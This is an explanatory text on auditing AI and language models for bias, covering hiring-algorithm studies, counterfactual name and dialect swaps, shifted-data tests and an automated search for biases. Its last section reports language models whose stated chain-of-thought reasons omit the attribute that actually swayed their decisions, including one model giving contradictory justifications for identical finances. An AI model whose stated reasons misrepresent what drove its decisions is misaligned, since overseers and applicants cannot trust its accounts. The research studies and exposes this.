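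Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total, because about 60% of applicants had no race on record and they could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. Their figures for race and gender combined are higher, with 43.84% of Black women's applications going to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of that increase may be arithmetical, because the combined analysis compares each group's rate with the highest rate among more groups, and the highest of many noisy rates tends to be too high.

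The study can't show why the gaps arose. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and a person close to poverty may play it differently from someone who has never gone hungry. The classifiers also learn from each client's current staff, who may not be diverse. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. Adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation under US law, but it does not prove that an equally useful and fairer model was available.

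The vendor aims to remove bias from every model before release, and outside researchers it funded found that the seven models they inspected were trained with constraints against adverse impact. A constraint that holds for the people in the training data can still fail for later applicants.

*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. The data agreement let pymetrics remove confidential information from the paper during a 30-day review but not block the findings. A public audit summary from Harver lists one overall ratio per group, such as 0.914 for Asian applicants, which hides any differences between positions.

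Testing each position separately misses a harm that builds up across employers. The vendor reuses each person's game records for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each decision were independent and carried the average 41.8% chance of rejection, roughly 3% would have received none.

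### Building a counterfactual pair

To find out whether an attribute causes a gap in outcomes, the auditor has to change that attribute and keep everything else the same. Economists have long tested human recruiters this way by sending out fictitious résumés under different names. In the largest such study, which Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. A model is easier to test than a recruiter because the auditor can run it on the same résumé as many times as needed.

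1. Collect real inputs of the kind the model will handle, such as past applications with the personal details removed.
2. Write two versions of each that differ only in the cue for the attribute. Use many names or phrasings per group, because any single one may have associations of its own.
3. Submit the two versions separately with identical instructions. If the model's answers vary from run to run, repeat each query or record the probability of each answer.
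4. Add control pairs that swap one name for another from the same group. The resulting changes indicate how much the model reacts to any edit at all.
5. Count the flips in each direction as well as the average change. Opposite flips cancel in an average, just as opposite gaps cancel in a pooled ratio.

Paired comparisons can detect much smaller effects than group comparisons. Suppose a model invites about half of 1,000 applicants, and changing the name on each application turns 40 invitations into rejections and 15 rejections into invitations. The invitation rate falls by 2.5 percentage points. Between two groups of 1,000 different people, a gap of that size would give a z of only 1.1, because applicants vary so much. In the paired comparison, only the changed decisions count, and z is (40 − 15)/√(40 + 15) = 3.4.

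The weak point of changing one attribute at a time is that any signal of the attribute also carries other information. An auditor can't change an applicant's race and leave all else equal, so they change something that signals race instead.

| Cue | Advantage | What else may change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attribute ("the applicant is Black") | No doubt about which attribute it signals | Few real applicants write this, and it may trigger a model's training against overt bias |
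| Name | Appears on nearly every application | Social class, age, religion, nationality, how common the name is |
| Dialect | Occurs naturally in messages and interviews | Formality, apparent education, region |
| Club, sport or college | Common on résumés | Interests, family income, relevant experience |

A flip after a name change therefore shows that the name influenced the decision. Showing that race influenced it takes more evidence, and the best evidence is agreement between several race cues with different side effects. Cyberey and colleagues, however, got conflicting results from different race cues.

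### Dialect as the only cue

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models respond to race when the text never mentions it. The researchers adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge speakers of two languages or dialects. They gave the models tweets in African American English or in Standardized American English, followed by an unfinished sentence about the writer, such as "A person who says this tends to be". They then compared the probability of each completion, such as "intelligent" or "lazy", between the two dialects.

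The study used two sets of tweets. One contained 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English that kept the same meaning, to isolate the effect of dialect. The other contained 2,000 unrelated tweets from the two dialects. These also differed in topic, as real speech does, so they were closer to what a deployed model would process. The two sets gave broadly similar results, so the published figures combine them.

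Across 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the associations with African American English were strongly negative. GPT-4's top five adjectives for speakers of the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". An audit that named the group would have missed this, because when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

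Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to make decisions about the writers. When the models matched writers to occupations, they linked African American English to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and the standard variety to jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. In an imaginary trial with a tweet from the defendant as the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for the standard variety. For a defendant who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for the standard variety. The conviction gap appeared in every model they could test, and the death-sentence gap appeared in all but the smaller T5 model.

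Hofmann and colleagues found that single features of the dialect, such as "finna" for something about to happen or "be" for a habit, were each enough to produce the stereotypes, and that texts with more of these features produced stronger stereotypes. They also tested whether the models mark down any dialect or any non-standard or careless writing, and this did not account for the results.

Training on human feedback improved only the direct answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, while for speakers of the dialect it barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. This comparison covers only one pair of models, but Sun and colleagues found a similar result when they compared Llama 3 before and after alignment.

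Courts do not sentence people based on a tweet, so the percentages do not predict how a court's software would behave. Swapping the dialect exposed a dependence that naming the group did not, which is the result that matters for an audit.

### Word pairs and forced choices

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, started with GPT-4, which showed little or no bias on three standard benchmarks. One of these benchmarks asks questions that the text gives too little information to answer, and GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

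They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. A language model has no useful reaction time, so Bai and colleagues gave it a list of words and told it to write one of two group labels after each. For two groups a and b, and the words that a stereotype links to each, the score is

bias = (share of a's words that fit the stereotype of a) + (share of b's words that fit the stereotype of b) − 1

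A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means every pairing follows the stereotype. In one published answer, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When given "black", "white" and 16 pleasant or unpleasant words, it paired all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1.

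Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found significant bias on 19, all except those using Asian and Hispanic names. Racial bias scores were highest when the labels were "black" and "white" and lower when they were names, which fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that an aligned model may treat these words as colours.

A high score is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model that tends to group pleasant words under one label and unpleasant words under the other will score close to 1 or −1 even if it only slightly prefers one label. The direction of the score across many randomly ordered lists is more informative than its size.

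In the second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people from different groups and then divided two roles between them, such as an executive and a secretarial position. Bai and colleagues used relative decisions because psychologists have found that they reveal implicit bias in people better than separate ratings do. GPT-4 tended to recommend the candidate with a Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic name for the lower-status job.

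The decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance, again on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The average effect was modest. The reported test statistic (t = 36.25 from about 26,500 decisions) implies an average of at most about 61%, because scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. With so many decisions, even a small departure from 50% would have been statistically significant.

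The two tests can also give different results. *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a 2025 survey, treats word association, generated text and decisions as separate places where such bias can appear. In the data of Bai and colleagues, word scores rose with model size but decision scores did not. An auditor of a hiring tool should therefore give the decisions more weight. However, the decisions in this test come from a forced choice in which one candidate must get the worse job. A tool that ranks applicants against each other may therefore show a bias that does not appear when a tool scores them one at a time.

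There is little evidence on later models. *Could you be wrong* (2025) repeated one of the word-pairing prompts in a single conversation with ChatGPT and again got biased pairings. When then asked "could you be wrong?", ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own answer. The newest models in the two larger studies date from 2023 and early 2024, so an auditor should reuse the studies' designs to test the current model.

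### Inputs that nobody can pair

A counterfactual test covers only the prompts that the auditor thought to write. One of the scenarios Bai and colleagues used, drawing contests between imaginary preschoolers, is very different from a hiring prompt with a recruiter's instructions, a job description and a three-page résumé. Such differences can change the result. Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic details to hiring prompts revealed gaps that simpler prompts had missed. The safest template is the deployed system's own prompt, with real documents and the real decision rule.

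Even on a realistic résumé, swapping the name leaves other cues to gender, such as a career break or a list of hobbies, a weakness that Cyberey and colleagues point out. Rewriting the whole résumé would remove more cues, but it would probably change the qualifications too.

Some inputs have no separate entry for the attribute an auditor wants to change. The pymetrics games, for example, record how a person plays, and no entry in that record stands for race. An auditor can't produce the record the same applicant would have had as a member of another group, so of the two tests, only the group comparison works. Medical scans have the same problem.

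## Testing on shifted data, and what a pass does not show

An auditor who can't edit a person's race in a scan or a game record can instead test the model on different data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses cases that differ in a known way from the training data, such as scans from another hospital. If the model relies on a shortcut that worked only in training, its accuracy should fall. The test needs only black-box access and labelled cases. A failure is good evidence that something is wrong, but a pass is much weaker evidence that nothing is, because the shortcut may also work on the new data.

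### Why a shortcut should fail on new data

Developers normally test a model on a random part of the data that they kept out of training. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them will do well on that test but fail on pictures of cows on a beach.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such shifted tests as the backbone of research on robust models, and notes that some reporting standards for medical AI require them. Many researchers also define spurious correlations by this test. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) quotes papers that call a correlation spurious if it holds in the training data but not in the test data. By that definition, a proxy for race that works at every hospital isn't spurious. An auditor should instead ask whether the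 correlation has a proper bearing on the task, however widely it holds.

When a shift reverses a shortcut, the drop in performance is easy to see. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes models trained on clinical data with an extremely strong artificial correlation. The models relied on it completely and did worse than chance once the researchers flipped it.

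*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features whose link to the label stays the same across several training environments. The researchers built nine text-classification tasks from three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. In all nine, ordinary training was more accurate on data like the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, but less accurate when the researchers inverted the shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A developer who chose by the usual test score would therefore have picked the model that did worse on the inverted data in every task.

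### Running the test

1. Name the suspected shortcut and choose a shift that should break it. If a hiring model may rely on the applicant's college, look for an employer whose successful staff came from other colleges.
2. Collect cases from the new setting, and record both the correct label and the attribute for each.
3. Sort the cases into groups, one for each combination of attribute and label. With two colleges and two labels there are four groups.
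4. Run the model with its weights and decision threshold unchanged, and compute its accuracy in each group.
5. Do the same with held-out data from the original site. If accuracy falls mainly in the groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the shortcut is the likely cause. If it falls equally in every group, the cause may be something else, such as poorer scans.

The usual summary is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. For a model f and groups g = (attribute, label), it is

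worst-group accuracy = min over g of P(f(X) = Y | g)

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) points out that some groups may be missing from the training data altogether. In that case, the shortcut correlates perfectly with the label, and training gives the model no reason to prefer the proper feature.

### Classifiers that look alike

Suppose an employer tests three classifiers on applicants, half of whom can do the job. The merit classifier uses work samples and is right 95% of the time in every group. The proxy classifier uses only the applicant's college, which predicts correctly for 95% of the people in the training data. The mixed classifier uses both the work samples and the college, so it is right for 97% of applicants whose college predicts correctly and for 80% of the others.

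| | Original site (college right for 95%) | New site (college right for 95%) | Balanced data (college right for 50%) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit classifier | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Proxy classifier | 95% | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Mixed classifier | 96.2% | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The new site may differ in employer, applicants and year, but if college is still linked to ability there, overall accuracy can't distinguish the merit classifier from the proxy classifier, and it ranks the mixed classifier first. Accuracy ranks the three correctly only on the balanced data.

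Worst-group accuracy could in principle expose the proxy at the new site too, because the college is wrong for 5% of applicants there. The difficulty is that 5% of 1,000 applicants is only 50 people, 25 of them able and 25 not. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n cases is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 90% on 50 cases is uncertain by about 8 points either way. If the mixed classifier scores 80% on a group of 25, the margin is 16 points, and the auditor can't rule out that the mixed classifier is as good as the merit classifier. A margin of 3 points at 90% accuracy requires about 384 cases in each group. If each group makes up 25 of every 1,000 applicants, the auditor would have to label more than 15,000 people, so it usually takes less work to seek out the rare cases.

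Small groups also make the measured worst-group accuracy too low, since the lowest of several noisy numbers tends to be low by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of four groups of 50 examples, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 86%.

One way to check whether chance explains the variation within a group is to shuffle the group labels and see how much variation remains. D'Amour and colleagues did this with ten skin-condition classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The classifiers' accuracy varied more on some skin types than on the test set as a whole. Chance could easily explain the variation on type II skin (437 images), but less easily the variation on type IV (798 images, p = 0.03).

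### The auditor has to suspect the attribute

The auditor has to choose the groups. If the auditor sorts applicants by college but the model relies on hobbies, every group will contain a mixture of hobbies, and the failures may average out within each group.

Average accuracy can hide failures on parts of the shifted data. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on shifted data too, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Researchers often take it as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the pattern can result from pooling dissimilar examples. Their method, OODSelect, searches the shifted data for subsets where the pattern breaks down, and it found coherent ones in widely used benchmarks. An auditor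 could use such a search to find groups that nobody listed, but it needs labelled data from the new setting and a collection of models to compare.

### The new data have to break the correlation

Testing a model at another hospital does not change correlations that exist at every hospital, such as a difference between racial groups in access to care. Popular benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training often comes top in OOD tests that should penalize it because many of the test sets contain no harmful change in the spurious correlation. *Spawrious* (2023) gives the example of a well-known satellite-image benchmark whose test images date from several years after the training images but do not reverse the correlations found in training. In Stanford HAI's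 *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says people in the field tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

Labeling new cases is expensive, so researchers have developed methods to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods failed on subgroups defined by a strong spurious correlation, which is where an auditor most needs them. Five of the methods did reasonably well on subgroups without one, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. A likely reason for the failure is that a model using a shortcut can be just as confident when the shortcut is wrong, so its outputs contain no sign of the error.

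A vendor might instead point to its training method's good score on a public benchmark for spurious correlations. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that such results depend heavily on the benchmark. In published results, the method that did best on Waterbirds, which contains pictures of birds against land or water, came second to last on NICO++, another image benchmark.

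Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others in which the shortcut causes a similar amount of difficulty. They measure that difficulty as

K = log [P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | ordinary model)]

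The reweighted model is trained with more weight on rare groups, which makes it less likely to rely on the shortcut. K is therefore high when the shortcut does a lot of harm. It is 1.32 for Waterbirds but about zero for ImageNetBG, a benchmark of objects against different backgrounds. An ordinary model's accuracy barely differs between ImageNetBG's groups, so a good score there is no evidence that a method helps. MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, fails the agreement requirement. The chest X-ray benchmark CheXpert is among those that pass.

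Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a training method by its results on the valid benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data. When they tried this on eight datasets, it gave the best or joint-best worst-group accuracy on five, mostly by less than a point. Calculating K requires group labels, so the advice helps only someone who already knows which attribute to worry about.

### Deployment has to resemble the test

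Even a well-designed test on one hospital's patients may not predict whether a model will be fair at another hospital. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* tests this with 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from Boston. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained one network for every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), six training methods, twelve settings and three random seeds. They then ran the networks on five other X-ray collections, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam.

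They concentrated on missed illness. For the task "no finding", the fairness gap was the difference between groups in the share of ill patients whom the model declared healthy. For the three other tasks it was the difference in false negative rates. On the Boston data, the gap between the youngest and oldest adults reached 30 points. The researchers measured encoding with a probe on each network's activations. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps:

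| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

The researchers acknowledge that a correlation across models doesn't prove that the networks used the information they encoded. A training setting that changed both encoding and fairness could produce the same correlation.

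Several training methods closed the fairness gaps on the Boston data with little loss of accuracy. For "no finding", however, models with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were consistently more accurate elsewhere, but fairness often did not transfer. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on the other data, and in 3 more the correlation was positive but weak (below 0.5). The correlations ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, with groups defined by age, to −0.50 for collapsed lungs, with groups defined by sex and race together.

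To explain these changes, Yang and colleagues split the gap at the new site into two parts:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate)

One network trained on Stanford patients declared ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate there, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. On Boston patients, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. An auditor testing for sex bias at Stanford would have passed this network, and would have been right about Stanford patients.

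The researchers then asked how a developer with data from only one site should choose a network. They kept the networks with adequate accuracy and compared eight ways of choosing among them, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute. Picking the network whose activations contained the least information about the attribute worked better than picking the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original site. The training method that best preserved fairness penalises a network for encoding the attribute. The published p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but they appear to come from comparing bootstrap resamples, so they don't indicate the size of the benefit. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the evidence on racial fairness at a new site comes from a single outside hospital system.

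### How little should a model encode?

It would be easy to conclude from these results that a model should encode nothing about race or sex. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, show why that can backfire. If a model's activations contain no information about the group, its selection rates must be the same in every group. When the groups differ in how many people have the condition or ability in question, equal selection rates force errors:

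e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|

Here e is the share of wrong decisions in a group and π is the share of people whose correct label is positive. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B can do a job, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, and all the errors could fall on one group.

There is a less drastic option, which removes group information only among people with the same label. The activations of able men and able women then look alike, but the model can still select more people from the group with more able members. Parikh and colleagues compared both options with ordinary training on five tabular datasets and two X-ray tasks, after discarding some positive cases to make the groups more unequal. For five of the seven, the gaps in error rates between groups were:

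| | Ordinary training | Group information removed | Removed only within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Adult | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| X-rays: fluid in the lungs | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-rays: enlarged heart | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Removing all group information widened the gap on four of the five tabular datasets. On the Dutch data it also cut the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. On the X-rays it narrowed the gap, which fits the Boston results. But removal from the X-ray models was far from complete, since probes could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.65. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies saw benefits because their methods left some of the information in place.

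They also found that models trained in the ordinary way encoded more about the group than the task required, which they regard as a real risk. The two studies therefore agree more than their main claims suggest. An auditor can take both into account by running the probe separately for each label. If the probe still predicts the group well, different base rates can't explain the result, although real differences in how a disease looks might.

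Some types of fairness also survive a shift better than others. When Parikh and colleagues changed the base rates after training, the gap in selection rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19 in the models without group information. In the models where group information had been removed only within each label, the gap in error rates stayed small (0.05 before the change, 0.03 after).

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, offer more direct evidence that encoding can contribute to a gap. They erased the linear traces of age, sex and race from the activations of a frozen medical image model, then retrained the small classifier on top. Before the erasure, the classifier wrongly declared ill patients healthy 16.7 percentage points more often when they were under 40 than when they were in the largest age group. Afterwards the difference was 5.4 points. The Black–White gap also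 fell, from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the uncertainty was too large for a firm conclusion. With a second image model the age gap fell much less, from 13.6 to 10.1 points, and on a second dataset the fairness gaps followed a different pattern. Kim and colleagues had found almost no change in the racial gap when they removed race from similar models, so whether encoding contributes to a gap seems to depend on the model, the attribute and the patients.

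### A pass belongs to one trained model

Sometimes a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data so much that any good model will learn it. D'Amour and colleagues mention the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, so a model trained on such photographs must use them to reach the highest possible accuracy. Every training run should produce the same defect, so testing one model reveals it in all of them.

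In other cases the data don't determine which model training produces. Let R(f) be a model's average error on data like the training data, and let F* be the set of models with nearly the lowest R that a training procedure could produce. The procedure is underspecified if F* contains many different models. Some may rely on gender and others not, and which one the developer gets depends on a trivial detail such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples.

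D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this with BERT, an early language model. They trained it from scratch five times with different seeds, then trained each copy 20 more times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models were about equally good at the task, with scores between 0.87 and 0.90. To measure their gender associations, the researchers computed for each profession

similarity("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − similarity("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking")

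A model that doesn't link the profession with gender should show a difference of about zero. The correlation between these differences and the actual share of women in each profession was about 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others, although the models differed only in their random seeds. A model's test score was a poor guide to its gender associations (rank correlation 0.21). In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

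OOD results can vary in the same way. Across training runs of an image classifier pretrained on a very large dataset, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points on ordinary pictures and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones. Ten otherwise identical models for detecting diabetic eye disease also differed more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set.

A pass therefore applies only to the exact weights that the auditor tested. If the developer retrains the model, even on the same data with the same code, the auditor has to start again. Underspecification can also help reduce bias. Accuracy is only weakly linked to gender associations, so a developer can train several versions and keep the least biased one with little or no loss of accuracy.

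### When no available case separates two models

In the extreme case, a fair model and a biased one give the same answer on every case the auditor has. Let D be all the inputs that the model is meant to handle, and let Dₐ be the part of D for which labelled cases exist. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviourally identical on Dₐ if

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every x in Dₐ

In the problem of behaviourally identical classifiers, an auditor must work out which of two classifiers is more accurate on D as a whole, without any labelled case on which they disagree. The auditor may inspect the activations that both classifiers compute on inputs from Dₐ. In an easier version, the auditor also sees unlabelled inputs from the rest of D, which can help greatly in looking for bias. For example, if the classifiers disagree only about graduates of certain colleges, the auditor has found the attribute, even without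 knowing which of those graduates are able.

The employer above would face this situation if all the able applicants in the records, and no others, had attended one group of colleges. A perfect merit classifier and the proxy classifier would then agree on everyone. Comparing accuracy, selection rates or worst-group results would not distinguish them, because these measures depend only on the classifiers' answers. Counterfactual pairs would still work, since the auditor could swap the college on each application and check that the answer stays the same. The problem is most serious for inputs that nobody can edit convincingly, such as scans, where the remaining option is to look inside the model, as researchers did in the SHIFT experiment with a classifier that had learned gender instead of profession.

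A developer might object that a bias that appears on no realistic input harms nobody, and this is partly right. If two classifiers agree on every person the system will ever assess, replacing one with the other would change nobody's decision. A hospital that uses a model once, to sort an archive it has already checked in full, could reasonably stop testing at that point.

The objection assumes more than an auditor can know about most systems, because the auditor has seen only a sample of the realistic inputs. If none of 1,000 test cases breaks the correlation, the true share of cases that break it could still be as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, where n is the number of test cases). Among the 4.2 million applications that pymetrics processed, 0.3% would be about 12,600. Realistic inputs also change. Boston patients were realistic inputs for the network trained at Stanford,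 but its gap between women and men appeared only when it was applied to them.

The objection is stronger when a dependence appears only after an auditor alters a model's activations directly, because the altered activations may not correspond to any possible person. The auditor should then look for a real or plausible input that produces the same change in the decision.

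## Searching for biases nobody listed, and reading the model's stated reasons

Counterfactual pairs and shifted data can only expose a bias that somebody thought to test for. A lender might check its model for race and gender bias and never test whether it favors applicants who write formally. An auditor without access to the model's internals can look further by using automated search to propose and test many attributes at once, or by reading a language model's chain of thought, which may show what the model relied on. Automated search has found biases that earlier manual audits missed. The chain of thought is much less reliable evidence, especially when an attribute doesn't appear in it.

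### Letting a language model propose the suspects

Arcuschin and colleagues built a search for unverbalized biases, meaning attributes that shift a model's decisions but that the model doesn't cite as reasons in its chain of thought. The search requires only black-box access. They applied it to seven language models and three decisions: whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 synthetic applications) or admit a student (1,500 synthetic applications).

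1. **Group the inputs.** A program sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and picks three from each, so that 30 examples cover most of the variety in the data.
2. **Propose concepts.** A language model reads the 30 examples and lists attributes that might sway a biased person. It never sees the audited model's answers. For each concept, it writes one instruction for adding the concept to an application and one for removing it.
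3. **Write the pairs.** A cheaper model follows these instructions to produce two versions of each application. To vary gender, for example, it might change "Neil" to "Neila".
4. **Discard confounded edits.** Another model rates up to 100 pairs per concept on a five-point scale for how well they isolate the concept. The search drops the concept if fewer than 75% of the pairs score 4 or 5.
5. **Set aside concepts that the model cites openly.** If the audited model already gives the concept as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications, the search does not test it.
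6. **Test the rest.** The audited model judges both versions of 200 applications, then of more and more, and the search counts how often the decision flips in each direction.
7. **Check the reasoning.** For the pairs where the decision flipped, another model checks whether the reasoning cited the concept. The search drops concepts cited in more than 30% of these cases and reports the others if the difference in flips is statistically significant.

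### Sixty flips against thirty

Step 6 uses McNemar's test, the calculation behind the earlier example of changed names, which counts only the pairs where the decision flipped. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the version with the concept succeeds, and c the number in which only the version without it succeeds. The test computes

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 loan applications and finds b = 60 and c = 30. The approval rate differs by (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points, and z is 30/√90 = 3.16. The probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone is about 0.0016.

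That would be convincing if the auditor had tested only one concept. With 40 concepts and the usual cut-off of 0.05, the auditor should expect two false alarms if none of the concepts matters. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The Bonferroni correction, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, divides the cut-off by the number of tests, giving 0.05/40 = 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The p-value of 0.0016 is just above the new cut-off, though a split of 61 to 29 would have passed.

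The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues applied to hiring records, is more lenient than Bonferroni because it limits only the share of false alarms among the findings. The p-value of 0.0016 would pass if at least one of the other 39 concepts had a smaller one. This correction suits an auditor drawing up a list for further testing, but Bonferroni is a better fit if each finding will be published as established.

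Checking the results after every batch raises the risk of a false positive, so the search requires stronger evidence early on. After a fraction t of the applications, z must exceed its final cut-off divided by √t. With 40 concepts the final cut-off is about 3.23, so a concept needs a z of 6.5 after a quarter of the applications and 4.6 after half. The search also drops concepts that have less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. These stopping rules saved about a third of the cost, and the whole study cost roughly $5,000, or $97 for each bias reported.

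### What the search found

The search reported 52 biases. Those involving gender, race and ethnicity were mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points.

| Task | Models favouring women | Models favouring racial or ethnic minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 of 7 (by 2.8–5.1 points) | 5 of 7 (by 2.7–5.1 points) |
| Loans | 5 of 7 (by 1.5–2.8 points) | 2 of 7 (by 2.0–6.0 points) |
| Admissions | 3 of 7 (by 2.6–6.0 points) | 4 of 7 (by 2.6–5.8 points) |

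None of these biases favoured men or a majority group. The total of 52 overstates the number of distinct biases, because the search counts different ways of signalling an attribute separately. GPT-4.1's preference for women in hiring, for example, counts three times.

These biases run in the opposite direction to those Hofmann and colleagues found with dialect and Bai and colleagues found with forced choices. The studies used different models, tasks and cues, so both sets of results can be right. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. Their hiring task covered only one job, in software engineering, so it can't show whether the models would favour women for a nursing job. Karvonen and Marks had already found gender and race effects of 6 to 12 points by hand on the same résumés. Arcuschin and colleagues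 found smaller effects, which fits Karvonen and Marks's finding that chain-of-thought reasoning reduces the bias.

The search also found biases that the earlier work had not looked for. QwQ-32B's invitation rate was 4.0 points higher for applicants whose résumés mentioned Spanish, although the job description listed no language requirement. In loan decisions, two Gemma 3 models favoured formal over casual writing by 3.3 and 4.4 points. The same two models and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured fluent English over English with errors by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Errors in English can be a proxy for national origin, though a lender might see writing style as harmless.

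Spanish might likewise be a proxy for ethnicity. To check, Arcuschin and colleagues tested four languages on four other models. Adding Spanish raised the invitation rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and 2.0 points. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points in one model and by 0 to 2.5 points in the others. This pattern fits a response to ethnicity better than a general preference for multilingual people. However, each test used only 200 pairs, no result remained statistically significant after the full correction, and QwQ-32B was not among the four models.

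The same search found Claude Sonnet 4's preference for minority religions, described above (3.7 points, cited in 12.4% of the flipped cases). In one published pair, the two applications had identical finances. In the model's stated reasoning, one applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern, while the other applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

### How far to trust the findings

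The search replaces the auditor's list of possible biases with one generated by a language model, so it will miss any bias that the model doesn't generate and the auditor doesn't add. The results also vary between runs. In five runs on the same loan data with one Gemma model, the search found a gender bias every time but a bias for minority ethnicity only twice. An auditor should therefore run the search several times and add concepts from people who know the field.

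Many of the proposed edits change more than the intended attribute. Step 4 rejected 235 of 556 concepts, including 65% of those for hiring. One set of edits meant to vary the prestige of an applicant's school replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a two-year community college degree, and another meant to vary age also changed the length and seniority of the applicant's career. Rejecting both was correct, but a rejected edit leaves the attribute untested, and readers can't tell this from a report that lists only the biases found.

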